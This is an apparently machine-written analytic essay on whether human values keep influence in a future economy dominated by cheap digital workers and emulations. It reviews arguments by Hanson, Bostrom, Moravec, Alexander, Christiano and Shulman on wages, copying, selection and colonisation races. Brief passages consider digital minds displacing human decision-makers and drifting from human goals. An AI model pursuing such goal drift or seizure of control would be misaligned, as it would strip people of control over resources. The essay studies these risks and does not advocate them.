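# Cheap digital workers, costly humanlike minds, and the place of human values in the far-future economy

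## What is being compared, and three meanings of "share"

Since the 1990s, economists and philosophers have argued about what would happen to people and the things they care about in an economy where software does nearly all the work. Several of them expect the most efficient software to need far less energy, matter and computing than any humanlike mind, so that humanlike minds would end up as a vanishingly small part of a mature digital economy. They disagree about what would then happen to human values. Some expect those values to dwindle along with humanlike minds. Others expect human owners to keep directing the output, or think the efficient minds might themselves be worth valuing. Still others think the outcome depends on whether anyone can restrain the competition.

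"Human values" here means roughly what people pursue for its own sake. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists examples including humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting. He calls an agent that keeps consciousness and pursuits of this kind a eudaemonic agent. Its opposite is a fitness-maximiser, which puts everything it has into growing, copying itself or gaining resources.

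### Digital workers, humanlike minds and emulations

A digital worker is any software that does productive work. This deliberately broad definition covers both a payroll program and a disembodied software engineer with a rich inner life. A humanlike mind has roughly the faculties, feelings and interests of a person, whether it runs in a brain or in a computer. Because these categories overlap, the argument compares humanlike minds of either kind with the software that needs the fewest resources to make the same product. The resource gap is how many times more energy, matter or computing the humanlike mind needs than that software.

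The clearest case of a mind in both categories is an emulation, or upload. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model that, on suitable hardware, behaves in essentially the same way as the original. They hypothesize that this would require a complete record of the brain's parts and the local rules by which each part changes, but not an understanding of the brain as a whole.

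An emulation reproduces the causes of a brain's output as well as the output itself. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a language model trained on a person's diary, which reproduces only the output. The model may match the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make one up. A true emulation would find the memory or report that it had none.

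Nobody has emulated a human brain. Researchers have complete wiring diagrams of adult fruit fly brains, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method had yet recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. A startup, Eon Systems, claims to have connected an emulation of over 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body. When The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had not released the new part of the work. The idea of emulation still matters to the argument because it shows that moving a mind into software need not, by itself, change what the mind cares about.

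The move does change the economics. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, pointed out that a copied upload skips childhood and training, so it can start work as soon as the hardware is ready. A lender might finance the hardware and be repaid from the copy's future wages. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, add that an operator can delete an obsolete mind and immediately run the newest edition on the same machine. They also expect that designers could choose what digital minds want, including preferences that take no resources to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist.

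Editing an emulation is probably harder than copying it, because its makers can copy it without understanding how it works. They might run a million copies of a contract lawyer, Hanson's own example, without knowing how to remove her fondness for long lunches. Software written specifically for contract law need not have such a trait in the first place.

A mind in a computer also has no use for groceries. It needs hardware and power, so computing time is in effect its wage, and it can spend a raise on running faster. Hanson told Gizmodo how far competition would push that wage down for emulations. In each type of job it would fall to the cost of renting and running the hardware (*h*), plus the cost of training one emulation for the job (*T*) divided by the number of trained copies (*n*), plus whatever extra payoff (*e*) it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that kind of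 work:

*w* = *h* + *T*/*n* + *e*

The training term becomes negligible as the number of copies grows. If a training course costs a million dollars and a million copies share it, each copy has to earn back only one dollar. Each copy then costs little more than its hardware, and if hardware is cheap, that is far less than it costs to sustain a human body.

### The inference and its missing premise

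The argument that human values will lose out has three steps:

1. A humanlike mind costs more per unit of output than the cheapest digital worker.
2. Competition favours whoever uses the cheaper worker.
3. Human values therefore lose their influence over the economy.

If the claims about cost and competition are true, few workers will be humanlike. The conclusion about values does not yet follow, because it concerns what the work is for, and the premises concern only who does it. When tractors replaced horses on farms, the farms still grew food for people. The conclusion requires a further premise, roughly that the purposes an economy serves come to match the nature of the workers who run it.

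That premise could prove true. Workers might come to own what they produce, or seize it. Competition might also change the minds that make the decisions. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi imagines digital minds that have become the world's main decision-makers as well as its main inhabitants. Competition keeps reshaping them to suit their jobs, and their goals shift in the process, until the world heads in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen beforehand. This scenario requires the workers to be the decision-makers too.

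Assadi also describes a different arrangement, in which machines do most of the useful work and enforce the rules but pursue goals chosen by some group of humans. Those goals could stay the same for a very long time, because the machines need not age or die, error correction would protect their memory, and someone could reset them to an earlier state if their goals drifted anyway. The group's values would then persist even though humans did little of the work. Bostrom allows for something similar on a smaller scale, writing that many non-eudaemonic agents would be harmless to eudaemonic ones and some would be highly useful, much as other species are useful to people now.

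An owner with human values could also hire the same cheap workers as a ruthless rival. This is an example of strategy-stealing, which means copying a rival's best method of gaining resources while keeping one's own final goals. It works fully only if pursuing those goals uses no resources that would help the owner compete. An owner who gives a tenth of her income to orchestras has that much less to invest than a fitness-maximiser with the same income, and the growth or strength she forgoes is the competitive disadvantage of holding that value.

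### Workers, resources and control

"Humanlike minds will have a tiny share of the future" can therefore mean at least three things. The share of workers is the proportion of workers who are humanlike. The share of resources is the proportion of spending that goes on humanlike lives. The share of control is the proportion of resources that agents with human values direct.

These three shares can differ widely. Imagine an economy with 1,000 workers, of whom 990 are programs with no feelings or interests. The other ten are humanlike minds, who own all the programs. The economy produces 5,000 units of energy a year. The programs use 990 units to run, the owners use 3,000 for their own lives, and the remaining 1,010 go to whatever else the owners want, such as a telescope or more hardware. So 99% of the workers are not humanlike, but all of them serve humanlike owners, and human values determine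 how all the output is used. Small changes to the example can change each share separately.

| Version of the economy | Workers | Resources | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten owners spend 3,000 units on their own lives | 1% | 60% | 100% |
| The same owners live on 50 units and reinvest everything else | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Programs that seek only growth gain title to 90% of output; the owners spend 300 of their remaining 500 units on themselves | 1% | 6% | 10% |
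| All 1,000 workers are emulations who earn 4 units each, just enough for their hardware; an automated fund that seeks only growth takes the rest | 100% | 80% | 0% |

The last economy ranks best for human values by headcount, although nobody in it with human values decides anything. The thrifty owners in the second row look marginal by two of the three measures, but they could decide differently at any time.

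Control is also the hardest of the three to measure from the accounts. Suppose the thrifty owners reinvest because any owner who stops will fall behind and lose everything. They still legally own the whole economy, but they have little choice about how to use it. Bostrom expects an effect of this kind, in which powers that foresee losing the competition may cut back on their eudaemonic activities before any rival has overrun them. It is unclear whether the table should then give those owners 100%.

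### Why copying could drive incomes down

Much of the argument depends on population growth. In a Malthusian condition, population grows until average income only just covers the cost of staying in existence. The economist Thomas Malthus argued that higher wages would lead workers to have more surviving children, who would bring wages back down. Incomes have instead risen for the past two centuries, and Bostrom credits two limits on population growth: people want fewer children than they could support, and a newborn takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. A copy of an upload is mature immediately, and Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less.

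More territory would not solve the problem for long. If settlers expand in every direction at the speed of light, after a time *t* they will have reached a sphere whose radius is proportional to *t*. Each year they add a thin shell at its surface, so if matter is spread evenly, they gain resources at a rate proportional to *t*², as Bostrom notes, and their total holding grows as *t*³. Unrestrained copying multiplies the population by a fixed factor in every period, and this exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed power of *t*.

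Suppose the population doubles only once a year, which is slow for software. By year ten, the settlers hold 1,000 times as much as they did at the end of year one and number 512 times as many, so the average settler is better off. By year twenty, they hold 8,000 times as much but number 524,288 times as many. By year thirty, the average settler would have about a twenty-thousandth of what it had at the end of year one.

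In practice the population would never get that far, because people stop making copies, or the copies fail, once an extra one cannot pay for its own upkeep. That stopping point is the Malthusian condition, and reaching it requires someone who is both free to copy and willing to live on so little. Hanson thinks a few willing uploads would be enough to lower wages across a trade, since each could be copied to fill thousands of jobs. He grants that growth might stop earlier if almost no capable upload found copies worth making at the going wage. Law could also stop it earlier, and Bostrom suggests that such a law could be enforced by a singleton, a world order with a single top decision-making power that can prevent challenges to itself.

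### Dying out and shrinking as a fraction

A few people can be comfortable even when the average is low, so the Malthusian condition does not determine what happens to eudaemonic agents. Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which rivals could outcompete them. The rivals might gradually obtain the resources that eudaemonic agents originally held, until those agents have none left and become extinct. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller fraction of the population and control an ever smaller fraction of the world's wealth.

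Present energy figures show how wide the gap between these outcomes is. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's total energy supply exceeded 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 2 × 10¹³ watts. The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) gives the Sun's nominal output as 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts. Present human energy use is therefore roughly one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. An economy that captured all of that output could keep every living person at today's standard of living, flights and central heating included, using only about that fraction of its energy.

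This comparison understates the energy humanlike life needs, because energy statistics leave out the sunlight that grows crops and keeps the planet warm. A more generous allowance would reserve all the light that falls on the Earth. Using IAU values for the Earth's radius and the strength of sunlight at its distance, that is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, or one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Humanlike life could therefore survive in full on almost none of the solar system's energy.

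It might not survive, even though it could do so on very few resources. Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could hold off their competitors in the long run, and a claim that takes almost no resources to honour may still be easy to ignore if the claimant has no power. He also calls it a disaster if these agents survive with a shrinking share, because fitness-maximisers would use up resources that could have gone to more meaningful purposes. Hanson is much calmer about a similar prospect. He tells readers who would not want to be copied in great numbers to get used to leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

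Bostrom ultimately wants eudaemonic agents to have as many resources as possible in total, even if their fraction is smaller. He notes that property-owning robots with no feelings could in theory raise that total while lowering the fraction. For example, a tenth of 10,000 units is 1,000, which is more than all of 100 units. By that standard, a falling share is a loss only if the robots take resources that eudaemonic agents would otherwise have had.

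## The case that humanlike minds and their values are priced out

In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), published two years before Hanson wrote about the wages of uploads, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that a human mind could not earn a living in a mature digital economy without ceasing to be human. On this view, humanlike minds and human values both disappear because they cost something to maintain, and in a market where every mind lives on what it earns, none can afford to keep them. Bostrom and the blogger Scott Alexander later gave versions of the argument that leave out most of the details of Moravec's imagined future.

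### An uploaded human in Moravec's market

Moravec imagines a future in which most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network. Programs at least as clever as people live there alongside uploaded humans, and all of them sell their work for the memory and computing cycles they need to survive. Some turn raw matter into more hardware. Others do research, broker deals, run banks or make art that particular customers like. A mind that cannot cover its running costs shrinks and disappears, or merges with another venture. Moravec thinks the closest parallel today is the way corporations grow, split and fold.

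People in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, and Moravec concludes that an uploaded human mind would need a steady supply of sensations, from a real or simulated body, to stay sane. A chess program needs no such sensations because it works on a compact mathematical description of the position, and it displays a board only for the human player.

The human therefore needs two conversions to handle a piece of data. Software first has to turn it into a scene she can perceive, in which another program might appear as a demon, a record as a book and an accounting entry as a gold coin. Her own mind then has to turn the scene back into an abstract idea. Moravec compares her to a deep-sea diver plodding about among dolphins. To learn that a client owes 40 units, an uploaded accountant might open a treasure chest, count the coins and work out that 40 are missing,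 while her rival reads the number directly.

She could cut these costs in stages. First, she would replace the simulated body and the parts of her mind that interpret its sensations with a simpler program that has about the same effect on her consciousness. She would still seem to see colours and faces, but the program would supply only the details she noticed. She would still lag behind the artificial minds designed for the work, so she might next replace some of her innermost mental processes with programs bought from them. Moravec expects this to continue gradually until her thinking has lost every trace of a body. The resulting mind might be wonderfully clear, he writes, but it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

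Moravec grew surer of this over time. In 1992 he wrote that a few humans might find a niche making human-flavoured art, while others would feel a great economic incentive to streamline themselves. In *The Senses Have no Future*, Moravec (1997) called those niches "momentary" and said that most humans would be compelled to streamline. Both papers describe much the same market and use much the same reasoning, so the later one offers little new evidence for its stronger claim.

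He expects the surviving superminds to be as remote from human concerns as people are from the concerns of bacteria. He also suggests that if such minds spent even an infinitesimal fraction of their energy on the human past, they could replay all of history many times, in enough detail that the people in it would be alive again. There might be a great many of these people, but they would have no share of control.

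Moravec also presented the paper at a NASA conference, where the audience challenged his assumptions about the minds. According to Marc Millis's discussion notes, printed with *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec assumed that the machines would keep a Darwinian competitiveness inherited from people who had built them to dominate a market. Participants asked why minds that were practically immortal would keep a survival instinct, and whether they might get addicted to artificial pleasures instead. These are fair doubts about whether every mind would compete, but the economic argument requires only enough eager sellers to bring down the price, and a few can do that.

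### What a cheaper rival does to the wage

Suppose a humanlike mind needs 1,000 units of computing to check a contract, and a digital worker can do it equally well with one. If anyone can run the digital worker, sellers will undercut each other until the price of the job falls to about the price of one unit of computing. At that price, a humanlike mind would earn enough to pay for one of the 1,000 units it uses, or 0.1% of its upkeep.

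The figure of 1,000 is illustrative, and nobody has measured the real one. Moravec guessed that a body and its surroundings would take a thousand times as much storage as the brain, but storage is different from the computing needed to do a job.

Under Hanson's formula, an emulation earns roughly the cost of its own hardware, which is just enough to live on. Once a cheaper kind of worker can do the same job, the wage falls to the cost of that worker's hardware, which is too little for an emulation to live on. An economy staffed entirely by emulations at subsistence wages would therefore last only until someone wrote cheaper software that could do their work.

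Becoming somewhat more efficient doesn't help much either. If the humanlike mind cuts its needs from 1,000 units to 100, the price of its work covers 1% of its upkeep. At ten units the price covers 10%, and at two it covers half. The mind can cover its upkeep only when it needs as little as its rival does, so Moravec's streamlining has no obvious stopping point while the mind is still recognisably human.

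Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that a humanlike mind can find a job that pays for its hardware. The principle, which does hold here, is that a worker who is worse at everything can still gain from trade by specialising in whatever she is least bad at. Suppose a humanlike mind needs only 50 times as much computing as its rival to write songs. Songwriting then covers 2% of its upkeep, which is 20 times better than checking contracts but still far too little to live on. The hardware's owner could earn 50 times as much by running the cheaper songwriter on it.

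The price argument also assumes that buyers don't care who did the work. A customer who wants a song because a humanlike mind wrote it won't accept the cheap substitute, and Moravec's art niche presumably depends on such customers. The number of humanlike minds that niche could support depends on how much those customers have to spend, and they will be running out of money too if they are humanlike minds living on wages.

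### The outsourcers and the drudges

Moravec's human replaces parts of herself to survive. Bostrom's 2004 paper describes two scenarios, and in the first, the Mindless Outsourcers, minds reach much the same end by hiring help. Researchers learn to isolate individual abilities of uploaded minds and connect abilities from different minds. These modules can work with more partners if they follow a common standard, which makes them more productive, so there is pressure on everyone to standardise. Where several standards survive, some modules might specialise in translating between them.

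An upload then has less and less reason to do anything for itself. It can buy arithmetic for its accounts from a supplier Bostrom calls Arithmetic-Modules Inc., and hire a language module to put its thoughts into words. Eventually it might let a certified executive module read its goals and manage its assets. Some uploads would prefer to keep these abilities, as some people prefer to knit their own cardigans, but they would be less efficient and would fall behind those that outsource.

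Each purchase is sensible on its own, but together they may eventually leave nobody for the modules to work for. Bostrom notes that people generally assume a corporation has no consciousness beyond that of its members, and that they see nothing wrong in erasing a piece of computer code. An economy made up of vast colonies of modules, which are larger than a person, and single modules, which are smaller, might therefore contain no being whose welfare matters. It could be immensely rich, but "there would be nobody there to benefit from it". In his later book *Superintelligence*, which *Growing Children For Bostrom’s Disneyland* (2014) quotes, he called such a society "a Disneyland with no children".

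Bostrom argues that the modules could be efficient without being conscious, so their efficiency gives no assurance that they are conscious. He does not prove that they would lack consciousness. His complaint is not about machines replacing biological people, since he thinks conscious machines would matter just as much.

In his second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, there are as many conscious minds as before, but they have lost most of what makes consciousness worth having. Humour, dancing and friendship appeal to people because a liking for them once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. A digital economy might reward something else, perhaps ceaseless, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Minds content to do this would then get more resources and make more copies of themselves, while those that kept stopping to play would become rarer.

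Bostrom argues from present-day behavior that people's desires can differ from what would maximize their reproductive fitness. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but very few men do. Bostrom infers that human desires are poorly adapted to present conditions, and that selection would probably correct this if technology and society stayed the same for long enough. Selection can change beliefs faster than genes, as with the Hutterites, a religious community that opposes all birth control and has spread because its women have nine children on average. Play might still survive as a display of fitness that takes time and resources, but Bostrom gives several reasons not to count on it.

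He presents both scenarios as possibilities. The paper "will not claim that this is what will happen", he writes, and he sees no strong reason to accept or reject the assumption that evolution leads this way by default. He argues against the comfortable belief that because evolution has produced minds and civilisation so far, it will keep producing things worth having.

### Alexander's general form

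Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) extends the argument to almost any kind of competition. When people compete for one thing, someone may discover that sacrificing another value helps them win. Those who make the sacrifice get ahead, and the rest have to copy them or drop out. In the end, all the remaining competitors have lost that value, and their relative positions are about the same as before.

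*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a long reply on the blog Nintil, goes through one of his examples in detail. A lake has 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the combined waste wipes out all the profits. If every owner installs a filter, at $300 a month, they each make $700. An owner who then switches his filter off makes $999, and the others drop to $699. Switching off saves him $300 and costs him $1 whatever his neighbours do. Even if all the owners understand this, they can still end up with a polluted lake and no income.

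In a digital economy, leisure and love would be lost to competition, like the clean water in the earlier example. *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland*, another of Alexander's essays, argues that if minds in a Malthusian economy can edit themselves and each other, competition will remove everything that isn't as productive as possible. A few agents might give up some income for a principle, but they would eventually go extinct. Alexander thinks Hanson is much too relaxed about this. Alexander has a faint hope that conscious creatures might one day re-emerge as patterns in the economy itself, the way living things emerge from chemistry, though he calls that half of the essay "total crackpottery".

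Beren Millidge says in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) that Alexander's essay shaped his thinking. He summarises its worry as the possibility that AIs able to copy themselves very quickly could compete human values away. Joe Carlsmith, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete* (2025), separates this worry from the one about jobs. He asks whether good values can compete with "locust-like" ones, the kind a fitness-maximiser has, even if human labour is obsolete.

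Competition hasn't destroyed everything people care about so far. Alexander credits spare resources, the physical limits of human bodies, the need to please customers and voters, and people's ability to coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three. Rapid copying would use up the spare resources, machines can work without food or sleep, and businesses have little reason to please people with no job and no savings. He doubts that coordination will be strong enough without something like a singleton to enforce it.

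### Entry, turnover and the size of a mind

The price of checking a contract falls to one unit only if anyone can offer the cheap worker. If a single firm owned it, that firm could charge 999 units, still undercut every humanlike mind, and keep 998 units as profit on each job. A lack of competition among digital workers would therefore mainly change who gets the savings, and humanlike workers would still be priced out. They would keep the work only if someone barred digital workers from it altogether, and customers would then pay a thousand times as much as they needed to.

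*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that competition in real markets is much less ruthless than this. Perfect competition doesn't exist, people who deal with each other repeatedly tend to cooperate, and rivals sometimes stop fighting, as PayPal and X.com did when they merged in 2000 after a contest in which many of PayPal's staff had worked 100-hour weeks. The reply also defends cartels, arguing that if they were inefficient, other firms could profit by entering the market. But easy entry would also undermine humane agreements. Two firms can agree to give their workers weekends off only as long as a third can't easily set up and work through them, and copying a trained digital worker would make setting up very easy.

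Selection also takes time, and it needs resources to change hands. Suppose a fixed stock of hardware is split evenly between minds that always work and minds that play for a tenth of the time, and both kinds are equally good at the job. After each round, an auction reassigns the hardware in proportion to what each group produced. The ratio of the tireless group's hardware to the playful group's then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per round and reaches about 100 after 44 rounds. That takes ten months if a round lasts a week, or 1,100 years if it lasts 25 years, roughly a human generation. If the playful minds own their hardware and never have to put it up for auction, they keep their half.

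A laboratory experiment shows how thorough selection can be when nothing interferes with it. In 1967 the biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the process. Kaj Sotala reports in *Technology will destroy human nature* that after 74 generations the strand had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. It no longer had to make a protein coat or do anything else except copy itself, and the strands that copied fastest took over. Sotala fears that people will shed their humanity in the same way once technology has made it unnecessary.

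The parallel is weaker than it looks, because only copying speed mattered in Spiegelman's dishes. A mind that sells its work also has to please paying buyers, so the traits that survive depend partly on what those buyers want. Bostrom also notes that minds, unlike plants and animals, can form alliances and might even be able to make them permanently binding. In an open struggle for resources, some eudaemonic agents could join the winning side in return for lasting protection, even if they were less efficient than their rivals.

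On outsourcing, Bostrom also concedes that the most efficient bundle of abilities might turn out to be roughly human-sized. A mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it, and both might have to fit the executive module that directs them. A market in standard parts would then never develop. He refers readers to the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 article on why firms exist, which argued that a firm does a job itself when arranging it through the market would cost more. The same reasoning can apply to a mind. If doing arithmetic itself costs a mind five units and buying it costs one, buying is cheaper only if explaining the problem and checking the answer cost less than four.

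Bostrom doesn't find this very reassuring. He suggests that human-type minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their modules at will or send high-bandwidth signals to each other. He also allows for minds that are about as complex as a person's but have a radically different architecture, and such minds might have no use for jokes or friendship.

### Minds that do not live on their wages

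The price argument does not apply to a mind with another source of income. If the mind that needs 1,000 units for each contract also needs 1,000 units to live for a month without working, then assets worth 100,000 units that return 1% a month would let it retire permanently. Cheap digital workers would not harm it and might well raise the return on its assets.

Owners could also support other humanlike minds. Bostrom, who favours taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds, points out two difficulties. A scheme that guaranteed every upload an income would quickly go bankrupt unless it limited copying. There is also a free-rider problem. A million people may all want humanlike minds to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution will make almost no difference, so they all spend the money on something else and the minds disappear.

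Those are good reasons to doubt that charity would support many humanlike minds, but much weaker reasons to expect an owner to stop paying for her own life or the things she enjoys. In Moravec's market, the worker, the owner and the customer are usually the same mind, so when a mind can't earn enough to survive, its tastes no longer affect demand. That doesn't follow where the owners are separate from the workers.

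## The case that owners' values direct the economy, whatever the workers are like

An owner who leaves all the work to unfeeling programs still has to compete with other owners, including any who want only to accumulate assets. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *Why might the future be good?* (2013) that she need not lose to such a rival, because competition rewards patient people whatever they are saving for.

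Christiano was answering people who think the world is sliding towards cutthroat competition and the end of empathy. He expects the future to be much more altruistic than the present. His argument has six steps:

1. Any agent that cares about the far future, whatever it wants to do there, has reason to survive and gather resources first.
2. If agents can plan this way and pass on their values exactly, competition does not favour one set of final goals over another.
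3. Competition does favour patience, because those who save end up with more than those who spend.
4. Preferences about the long term will therefore come to direct most resources.
5. The long-term preferences people have now are mostly decent ones.
6. The future will therefore probably be good.

The first four steps are about who ends up in control, and the last two are about whether they would do anything good with it.

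### Saving first and spending later

Christiano imagines two agents, one who wants to fill the universe with happy people and one who wants to fill it with copies of himself. If the first began by making people happy, the second could expand unchecked in the meantime. So the first will gather resources just as the second does, or organise others to stop him, and make people happy later. The two behave in much the same way while they compete, so neither gains an advantage.

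Both do have an advantage over someone who spends now. Suppose everyone earns 5% a year on their assets. Most owners spend 4% of their assets each year, so their wealth grows by 1%, while a patient few spend 1% and grow theirs by 4%. If the patient few start with 1% of all wealth, they will have about 16% of it after one century and more than 98% after three. The result is the same whether they are saving for happy people or for statues of themselves.

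Christiano gives other examples besides investment. People who care about the future may have more children to influence it, and people who care how their country is run in 100 years will use their political influence for that instead of for winning today's fights. He expects that after a thousand years of efficient selection, the most influential people will be those who cared at the start what the world would be like by then. Preferences about one's own life, at least on a narrow view of the self, would die out.

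Much of ordinary human life might disappear with them. People want most of the things on Bostrom's list of human values, such as games and friendship, for themselves and fairly soon. On Christiano's account, an owner who insists on enjoying them now falls behind owners who wait, while the wish for somebody to enjoy them eventually lasts.

### Why animals and foundations have not behaved this way

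The most successful creatures so far don't have all sorts of long-term goals, although we would expect them to if planners of every kind gather resources first. Christiano offers two explanations for this.

Animals, including people most of the time, follow drives and habits with mostly nearby effects rather than working backwards from a distant outcome. A lineage spreads if its members happen to want things that make them multiply, so evolution has filled the world with creatures that want those things. Christiano sees something similar in organisations. Those that value growth for its own sake can grow aggressively, while those with some other purpose find it hard to expand as a means to that purpose without compromising it.

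The other explanation is that people are bad at passing on their values. Children share their parents' aims only loosely. A donor who wants a foundation to last for generations has to hire staff, whose own views affect what it does, and its values slowly drift back towards those of the people available to hire. Even a family of brilliant long-range planners could not build up an advantage over centuries, because the great-grandchildren would have different aims. Christiano thinks machine intelligence could change this more than anything else, by letting each generation set the values of the next directly.

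Given these explanations, history is not strong evidence against the argument, but it doesn't support the argument either, because nobody has yet built an agent that plans over centuries and copies its goals without error.

A commenter on the essay pointed out that this assumes people would build such agents before much more evolution had taken place, give them the altruistic values people still had at that point, and make them able to survive among competitors of other kinds. Christiano agreed that he had not dealt with the transition to machine intelligence, when "our values could change in important ways". He put the probability that people would manage it above 50% but below 90%.

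Christiano was less worried about the competitors. He replied that a rival that can't reason about the future is weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. But the commenter was worried that the planners people can build in time, with values that stay fixed, might be less efficient than other designs. They might survive as a singleton but fail in open competition. Christiano's essay doesn't answer this objection, and the second step of his argument depends on an answer.

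### What patient owners would want

Selection for patience amplifies whatever long-term wishes people start with. Christiano thinks those wishes are fairly good, though he admits his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals. People seem to reason in a more public-spirited way about the far future than about next week, even when nobody will hold them to account. They mostly want to act on the views they would reach after reflection, and they dislike attempts to lock in hasty ones. He also sympathizes with many people's hopes for the future, even where they differ from his own.

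He does not worry much about loyalty to a family or nation. Few people with these loyalties want to spend a large part of civilisation's resources on their own group, and he thinks wanting people with some arbitrary trait to flourish is close to wanting people in general to flourish. He guesses that a successful bargain that included everyone's long-term wishes might turn out ten times worse than his own ideal, but probably not a thousand times worse.

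Christiano does not expect self-interest to have the same effect. Selfish people might make the world pleasant for themselves, but they have little reason to create as many others as they could, and he counts the existence of large happy populations as a huge source of value. Self-interest also would not ensure that later generations could be happy. If nobody aimed for that, he writes, almost all resources might go to "automation that doesn't experience anything", or to minds that crave survival and feel no joy. He finds it implausible that any law of nature makes productive minds happy.

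On this point Christiano is close to Bostrom, and it leads him to claim that altruists would create most of the world's value even if they controlled only 1% of its resources. For that to be true, a unit of resources in their hands must do more than 99 times as much good as the average unit elsewhere. This condition is easy to satisfy if the other 99% runs machinery that feels nothing, and much harder if it supports many selfish but contented people. Christiano describes his answer to how efficiently each group creates value as "mostly vague hand-waving". The claim also relies on his view that a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good, which an owner with different ethics might not share.

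### Hanson's colonisation race

Fifteen years before Christiano's essay, Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) described a contest in which colonists become extremely patient, but their patience does not help human values.

The contest is a race to settle space. A small probe, which Hanson calls a seed, lands at an "oasis" such as a star, builds a colony from the materials there, and launches more seeds towards other oases. Nobody enforces property rights in places no one has reached, so an oasis belongs to whoever lands first. The colonists start with varied values, act independently, and pass through many generations. Under these conditions, the colonists who can sustain the highest average speed eventually make up the leading edge of settlement.

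Suppose each hop covers a distance *x* and takes a time *T*, including the years spent growing at the oasis. A colony launches *N* seeds, and *A* is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip. The colonists at the front are those whose strategy makes

*x*/*T* as large as possible, subject to *N*/*A* ≥ 1.

The condition is that a colony must leave at least one successor on average. At the front, it leaves exactly one. If a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 500 survives, it has two successors, one more than it needs. A rival that launches as soon as it can build 500 seeds has only one successor, but that successor is further ahead. Competition at the front therefore puts any surplus into speed, including resources a colony might have used for a library.

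Colonists who fall behind inherit their ancestors' preferences, so they spend what they have on catching up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. He also proves that colonists in a steadily moving wave have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep pace with the wave. They are as farsighted as Christiano could want, but they use that patience to stay in the race. Anyone who plans to stop and enjoy the proceeds is at a disadvantage while the race continues.

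Property rules would be difficult to enforce. Hanson's 1998 email *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* explains that enforcers would move more slowly than colonists who ignored the rules, and that the resources needed to catch a cheat who got ahead would rise roughly exponentially with the cheat's lead.

Selection has more effect over more generations, and Hanson's colonists go through many because they make short hops. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, contrasts this with a design for long-range settlement that uses limited resources and only a few generations, which gives selection much less time to work. Hanson's confidence is modest. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), he gave at least a 5% chance that a similar set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5% of humanity's descendants in a million years.

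### Shulman's Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman, who later wrote *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* with Bostrom, replied to this picture in 2012 by imagining two neighbouring civilisations that start to colonise an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of rich, happy lives. The Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can colonise at nearly full speed until they reach the farthest galaxies they can, and only then use their resources to create good lives.

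While they race, the only resource their values use is the space needed to store them. A probe that can cross between galaxies and build more probes needs star charts, a store of technical knowledge and an AI to run it, perhaps many exabytes of data in all. Shulman guessed that instructions to create good lives later would add about one part in a billion. For a single exabyte, that is a gigabyte, enough for several hundred thousand pages of text. The instructions could be even shorter if the probe only had to obey orders sent out behind the frontier.

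Data storage would be only a small part of the probe's mass, next to its engines, fuel and machinery. Shulman therefore put the loss of speed at perhaps one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind. Meteorite impacts or uneven gaps between stars would cause far larger differences.

These figures are guesses about machines nobody knows how to build, but they could be badly wrong without changing the outcome. If the loss of speed were a million times larger, the Eudaimonians would end the same journey 10,000 light-years behind, about a tenth of the width of the Milky Way.

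The argument depends on the race being finite. If free resources extended forever in all directions, even a slightly faster side would eventually surround the slower one and take practically everything beyond it. Even at Shulman's original figure, the Eudaimonians would fall a trillion light-years behind over a distance of a trillion trillion light-years. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so only those within a few billion light-years are reachable.

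This also fixes a weakness in Christiano's argument. An owner who saves now to spend later will always lose ground to someone who never spends, once she starts spending. If waiting always gains her more, she must either wait forever or give up her lead. In Shulman's scenario, every reachable galaxy is eventually occupied. After that, further saving gains her no new territory, so she can start spending without falling behind.

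Shulman thought a finite race would also limit how many resources colonists burned. Early on, the Eudaimonians might match the Locusts in some very wasteful projects, such as dismantling solar systems to speed up other colonists slightly, because faster colonization would eventually mean more good lives. As the universe filled up, extra speed would win less territory, and the Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn the last oases.

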